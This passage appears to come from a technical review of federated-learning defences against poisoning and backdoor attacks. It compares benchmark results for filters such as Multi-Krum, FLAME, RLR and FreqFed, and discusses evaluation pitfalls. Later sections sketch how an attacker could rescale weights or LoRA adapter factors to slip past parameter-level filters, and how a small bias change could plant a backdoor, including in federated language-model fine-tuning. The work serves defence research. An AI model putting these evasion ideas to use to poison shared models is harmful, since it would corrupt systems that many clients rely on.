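Auror (2016) is the closest of their defences to a modern parameter-level one. The server splits the clients' values for each coordinate into two clusters and selects the coordinates where the two centres are far apart. It then clusters the clients on those coordinates and keeps the larger group. The table shows percentage attack success rates on CIFAR-10, averaged over seven targeted attacks, with average main-task accuracy, also as a percentage, in the last column.

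| Defence | One step, IID | One step, non-IID | Several steps, IID | Several steps, non-IID | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2 | 62.0 | 41.6 | 55.8 | 64.2 |
| Norm bounding | 54.0 | 52.6 | 53.2 | 58.3 | 70.8 |
| Multi-Krum | 9.1 | 8.8 | 8.3 | 8.2 | 68.0 |
| FLAME | 12.3 | 17.7 | 21.4 | 20.3 | 67.8 |
| SignGuard | 36.8 | 42.6 | 33.8 | 35.9 | 69.2 |
| Auror | 8.7 | 22.8 | 17.9 | 56.7 | 64.9 |

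Multi-Krum is the most reliable defence in this table, and norm bounding does little. Auror matches Multi-Krum in the first column, but in the fourth it is no better than having no defence. This may be because Auror selects coordinates on which clients split into two groups, and when clients hold different data, those splits can reflect the data rather than the attack. Any rule that selects coordinates by disagreement runs this risk, including FL-OA's indicator.

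The averages make most defences look better than they would against a strong attack, because two of the seven attacks, label flipping and AlterMin, had average success rates below 10% on CIFAR-10. The ordinary backdoor BadNets averaged 74.2%.

Multi-Krum also loses its lead when the attacker's goal changes. Against untargeted attacks on MNIST, its average accuracy was 57.2%, compared with 62.4% for plain averaging. Auror reached 73.8%, FLAME 76.6%, and FLTrust, the best defence on that test, 92.0%. FLTrust compares each client's update with one that the server trains on its own clean data, as FL-OA's auditor does.

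### RLR in BackFed

Dao and colleagues tested RLR, which corrects coordinates without rejecting clients. In the CIFAR-10 tests, they first trained a ResNet18 without attackers for 2,000 rounds, then for another 300 with the defence in place. The attack lasted 300 rounds. Ten of the 100 clients were malicious, the server sampled ten clients per round, and the Dirichlet parameter was 0.5. FEMNIST was already divided by writer.

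The table gives the average attack success rate over the last 30 rounds of the attack, followed by the highest rate in any round. A3FL optimises its trigger for the current model.

| Defence | Fixed patch, CIFAR-10 | Edge-case, CIFAR-10 | A3FL, CIFAR-10 | Fixed patch, FEMNIST | A3FL, FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2 / 70.5 | 46.6 / 50.5 | 96.9 / 98.2 | 65.2 / 67.9 | 60.1 / 61.6 |
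| Norm bounding | 48.9 / 59.4 | 46.8 / 51.5 | 90.0 / 95.5 | 66.9 / 69.1 | 64.7 / 66.0 |
| Krum | 5.1 / 20.2 | 32.5 / 48.5 | 31.9 / 58.0 | 0.2 / 0.3 | 3.4 / 9.0 |
| RLR | 11.3 / 100 | 2.8 / 100 | 64.5 / 100 | 0.2 / 0.2 | 0.2 / 0.3 |

On FEMNIST, RLR stopped both attacks completely. On CIFAR-10, each of the first two backdoors worked on every triggered image in at least one round, which may be all the attacker needs, although RLR's averages for those attacks look good.

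RLR also severely reduced the model's accuracy. Without attackers, the model reached 27.9% with RLR, compared with 73.3% with norm bounding, 68.2% with Krum and 74.8% with plain averaging. (The paper lists these figures among its FEMNIST results but doesn't name the dataset.) The 47-point loss relative to plain averaging is far larger than in earlier tests, so RLR may have succeeded on FEMNIST partly because the model had learned little.

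An attack called IBA, which trains a separate network to generate triggers, succeeded completely on CIFAR-10 against every defence except RLR, where its success rate averaged 60.8%. BackFed and IBA share at least two authors, which gives those authors a stake in the attack's strength but not in any particular defence.

### FreqFed beside FLAME

The comparison by Ye and colleagues is the most useful for parameter-level defences because it tests FreqFed and FLAME under the same conditions. The two defences cluster clients in much the same way, but only FreqFed selects low frequencies before clustering.

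There were 100 clients, 30 of them malicious, and the server sampled 25 per round. Malicious clients poisoned 20% of their data and used the split-trigger attack DBA. The researchers varied the data in several ways:

- label skew, where each client has only two or three classes, or a Dirichlet mix with a parameter of 0.1 or 0.5
- feature skew, where clients' images contain different amounts of noise
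- quantity skew, where clients have similar data but very different amounts of it

A defence counted as successful if it kept the attack success rate below 20% and lowered accuracy by at most three points compared with plain averaging. It generally had to catch more than 95% of malicious updates to succeed.

FLAME and FreqFed both succeeded in most cases but failed at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, with attack success rates of 91.9% and 93.5%. In plots of the CIFAR-10 clients, FreqFed separated malicious from honest ones more clearly than FLAME did at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5 and with three classes per client. This clearer separation is the only sign that selecting low frequencies helped, and it made no practical difference because FLAME also caught the malicious clients in both settings.

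The test at 0.1 combines label skew with quantity skew. Ye and colleagues divide each class among the 100 clients according to a Dirichlet distribution, so the number of images per client varies too. With 5,000 images in each of ten classes, a client has 500 images on average, with a standard deviation of about 470 at a parameter of 0.1 and about 220 at 0.5. Quantity skew alone made malicious clients harder to distinguish for both FLAME and FreqFed. A malicious client with few images makes a smaller malicious change. So the failure at 0.1 may not be due to label skew alone.

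Two of the other defences, FoolsGold and FL-Defender, compare clients only on the network's last layer. This is a simple form of coordinate selection, and it should help because a backdoor changes labels and so should affect the last layer strongly. But a client's mix of labels also affects that layer, so honest clients with different mixes can differ there too. Under label skew, the attack success rate was above 92% with FoolsGold and above 95% with FL-Defender. On LOAN, a set of loan applications divided by US state, these two were the only defences that succeeded, possibly because the mix of labels is similar from state to state.

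Ye and colleagues conclude that filtering clients before aggregation can't reliably stop backdoors when data are uneven enough. When the unevenness is mild, they still recommend FLAME, FreqFed and FLShield, which runs clients' models on other clients' data. Almost all their evidence comes from one attack, DBA. They argue that a defence that fails against DBA would do even worse against more advanced attacks, but in *BackFed*, Krum failed against one attack and stopped another that looks more sophisticated.

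### How settings reverse a ranking

Khan and colleagues identify six common weaknesses in how researchers test defences. They examine how these weaknesses affect results for trimmed mean and two defences that use clients' past updates, all under untargeted attacks. The other benchmarks show that similar testing choices can reverse the ranking of two defences. All figures in the table are percentages.

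| What changes | First result | Second result |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset (malicious updates caught) | CIFAR-10: Multi-Krum 83.0, DeepSight 10.4 | FEMNIST: Multi-Krum 26.3, DeepSight 93.7 |
| Data split (attack success, several steps) | IID: Auror 17.9, SignGuard 33.8 | Non-IID: Auror 56.7, SignGuard 35.9 |
| Form of attack (attack success) | Repeated, not scaled: Krum 5.1, norm bounding 48.9 | Once, scaled up: Krum 75.8, norm bounding 0.0 |
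| Metric (attack success) | Last 30 rounds: RLR 11.3, norm bounding 48.9 | Highest round: RLR 100, norm bounding 59.4 |

The second row comes from the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues and the others from *BackFed*.

**Dataset.** About 30% of the papers that Khan and colleagues surveyed used only MNIST, which Khan and colleagues call intrinsically robust because its digits are so easy to learn that an attack may fail regardless of the defence. A simple dataset can also hide differences between defences. With IID data and single gradient steps, SignGuard, Multi-Krum, FLAME and Auror all had average attack success rates between 10% and 14% on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 under the same conditions, the rate was 36.8% for SignGuard and between 8.7% and 12.3% for the others. Difficulty also depends on the amount and variety of the data. Ye and colleagues found that almost every defence failed on CINIC-10,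 which has the same number of classes as CIFAR-10 but 4.5 times as many images.

**Data split.** Around half the surveyed papers used IID data, which favours any rule that expects honest clients to agree. Adding noise to clients' images makes the test little harder. Ye and colleagues found that defences performed almost the same with noisy images as with IID data. They also tested when each of the three best defences began to fail as label skew increased. On CIFAR-10, FLAME failed once the Dirichlet parameter fell below 0.4, so one paper testing it at 0.5 and another at 0.3 could reach opposite conclusions.

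How well a defence performs in a test can depend on the share of clients that are malicious. In the tests by Gai and colleagues, FedCPA was as good as FLAME with 20% of clients malicious and useless with 30%. Zhang and colleagues tested Krum with 24 malicious clients out of 50, just beyond its limit, and its accuracy under untargeted attacks was about 35% lower than with five. When the share is very small, an attack may do no harm even without a defence. Khan and colleagues report that on text from hundreds of thousands of Stack Overflow users, an untargeted attack under realistic limits had no effect even on plain averaging, so such a test can't be used to distinguish a good defence from a bad one. Only 24% of the surveyed papers considered systems with very many clients, where each client takes part too rarely for the server to build up the kind of history FedDAB needs.

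The share of malicious clients may also explain why FLAME's results differ between evaluations. In *BackFed*, only 4.1% of the updates that FLAME rejected under the fixed-patch attack on CIFAR-10 were malicious. Rejecting clients at random would have worked better, since at least one of the ten updates in each of those rounds was malicious. Most of these rounds had one or two malicious clients, which joined after the model had converged. Ye and colleagues had seven or eight in a typical round, and FLAME usually found them. FreqFed also did well in their tests, but not against the lone, late attacker in the tests by Dai and colleagues. The experiments differ in other ways, but both results fit the earlier suggestion that clustering finds a group of malicious clients more easily than a single one.

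**Attack strength.** About 40% of the surveyed papers relied on simple attacks such as random noise or flipped labels. Khan and colleagues recommend attacks tailored to the defence. But more aggressive poisoning isn't necessarily harder to defend against. When clients had two classes each, FoolsGold failed when 20% of malicious clients' data was poisoned but succeeded at 40% or 50%. FLAME failed when malicious clients made one pass over their data but succeeded when they made three, six or nine. This supports the earlier suspicion that FLAME did so well in the tests by Abacha and colleagues because malicious clients made more passes than honest ones.

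Test results also depend on whether malicious clients share data. Dao and colleagues found that Neurotoxin and Chameleon rely on shared data, because attackers with different data choose different coordinates to poison. Sharing data in a test therefore makes these attacks stronger, but it may also make them easier for FoolsGold to detect.

Dao and colleagues also found errors in published code. For example, the code for 3DFed miscalculated the distances that DeepSight uses for clustering, which made DeepSight look much weaker than it is. Their own benchmark gives Multi-Krum an advantage by supplying the number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server would have to guess. Multi-Krum rejects exactly that many updates, so its false alarm rate in rounds without attackers is always zero.

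### Equal attack success, different models

Suppose two defences, P and Q, each face 16 honest clients and four malicious ones. Both reject all the malicious clients, but Q also rejects nine honest ones, including the only two with images of the tenth class.

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious clients rejected | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Attack success rate | 2% | 2% |
| Honest clients rejected | 1 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
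| Accuracy on classes 1 to 9 | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy on class 10 | 90% | 20% |
| Accuracy if all classes are equally common | 90% | 83% |
| Accuracy if class 10 makes up 2% of test images | 90% | 88.6% |

P and Q would rank equal if a paper reported only attack success. Their main-task accuracy differs by seven points on a balanced test set but by only 1.4 points if the tenth class is rare, even though the model is nearly useless to the two clients who have that class. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting accuracy for each class and each client. Only 4% of the papers they surveyed included any per-client evaluation.

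In *BackFed*, the rate of wrongful rejection is a poor guide to overall accuracy. In rounds without attackers, FLAME rejected 39.3% of honest updates and the model reached 72.6% accuracy. RFLBAT, another filter, rejected 7.7%, but the model reached only 70.7%. Accuracy may depend more on which clients a defence rejects, and whether it rejects the same ones every time, than on how many it rejects.

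Averaging main-task accuracy and the backdoor's failure rate, as FDCR's designers did, can still give the higher score to a much less accurate model. On BackFed's results for the fixed patch on FEMNIST, RLR would score (27.9 + 99.8) / 2 = 63.9 and norm bounding (73.3 + 33.1) / 2 = 53.2, assuming that the accuracy figures also come from FEMNIST and that the attack doesn't change them. RLR scores higher even though its model gets nearly three quarters of ordinary images wrong. A minimum accuracy, such as the three-point limit that Ye and colleagues set, prevents this.

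### Parameters as a proxy for behaviour

Better test settings would not answer *FedMID*'s objection that different parameters can compute the same function and similar ones different functions.

A single neuron illustrates the first half of the argument. Let its output be w₂ · max(0, w₁x), where w₁ is positive. For positive inputs x, this equals w₁w₂x, so the output depends on the weights only through their product. The weight pairs (1, 4), (2, 2) and (4, 1) all give 4x, although (1, 4) and (4, 1) are further from each other than either is from zero.

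The clients' shared starting point partly answers this objection, as the same neuron shows. Suppose the global model has weights (2, 2) and the clients' data require a product of 4.41. By the chain rule, the gradient of each weight is proportional to the other weight. The two weights start equal, so they receive equal gradients and stay equal. Every honest client that trains to convergence therefore reaches (2.1, 2.1) rather than (1, 4.41). This makes it reasonable to compare honest clients parameter by parameter, at least after short local training. The argument weakens as clients train longer and as their data differ more.

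It doesn't constrain an attacker, who doesn't have to send the weights that training produced. A client could instead send (2.205, 2), which gives exactly the same function.

| Weights sent | Update | FedCPA importance scores |
|---|---|---|
| (2.1, 2.1) | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.21, 0.21 |
| (2.205, 2) | (0.205, 0) | 0.45, 0 |

The second client has moved the whole change to one parameter and made the other look unimportant. In a network with 500 such neurons, an attacker can adjust 500 independent factors without affecting a backdoor already in the model. The attacker could search for the combination whose rankings or signs look most normal. It is an open question whether this would be enough to get past FedCPA or AlignIns on a real network.

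The shared start doesn't answer the second half of the argument. Suppose a neuron contributes 100 · max(0, x − b) to the score of the attacker's label, where x never exceeds 0.8 on ordinary inputs but equals 1 on triggered ones. With b = 1, the neuron has no effect on any input. With b = 0.9, it adds 10 to the score whenever the trigger is present, so a change of 0.1 in one parameter creates a backdoor. All updates within a round are small, so the shared start doesn't help a server tell this change from a harmless one.

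*FedMID*'s own comparison of intermediate outputs could miss this backdoor too. The neuron outputs zero on ordinary inputs with either value of b, so the difference appears only if the inputs happen to activate it. In practice, backdoors often leave some trace in a model's behaviour on ordinary inputs. Ye and colleagues' tests indicate how useful this trace is, because they included two defences that run each client's model on other clients' images. FLShield, which compares the models' losses on each class, was among the three best defences, though it failed under the most severe label skew. CrowdGuard, which compares activations throughout the network, succeeded only when the clients' images differed in noise. An honest model trained mostly on one class tends to predict that class too often, just as a backdoored model favours the attacker's label. Uneven data can therefore hide an attack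 in a model's behaviour as well as in its parameters.

### Adapter updates to language models

Khan and colleagues note that the evaluations they surveyed relied on image classification, though language models now receive much of the field's attention. In federated fine-tuning of a large language model, clients usually train only an adapter such as LoRA. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) claims that the assumptions behind older filters fail for adapter updates.

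The structure of LoRA gives some reasons to take the claim seriously. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W fixed and adds the product BA of two thin matrices. If W is 4,096 × 4,096 and the adapter has rank 8, B and A together have 65,536 entries, compared with 16.8 million in W. For any invertible 8 × 8 matrix R,

(BR)(R⁻¹A) = BA,

so an attacker can change every entry of both matrices without changing what the model computes. The single neuron above allowed one such factor, while each adapter of this size allows 64.

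If the server averages B and A separately, the product of those averages can also differ from the average of the clients' products. For example, if one client has B = A = 1 and another has B = A = 3, their products are 1 and 9, which average 5, but averaging B and A separately gives 2 × 2 = 4. A filter that judges B and A separately therefore doesn't directly measure each client's effect on the model. Multiplying the matrices before comparing clients would remove the ambiguity of R, but the server would then have to compare millions of entries again.

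Selection rules would also need new settings. FedCPA's default of 1% would leave about 655 parameters in each set for one such adapter. B normally starts at zero, so in the first round the change to each entry equals its value after training. FedCPA's importance score for that entry is then the square of the change and contains no separate information about the weight.

There is very little evidence on whether parameter-level selection works on adapters. When Dao and colleagues attacked two small language models, scaled-up malicious updates kept the attack success rate above 95% for 200 rounds after the attack ended. Dao and colleagues report no defences for these models. FreqFed usually failed in Zhao and colleagues' tests on LoRA fine-tuning, but there was no clean majority of clients for it to find in those tests. No published test of FedCPA, FDCR or AlignIns on adapter updates is known.
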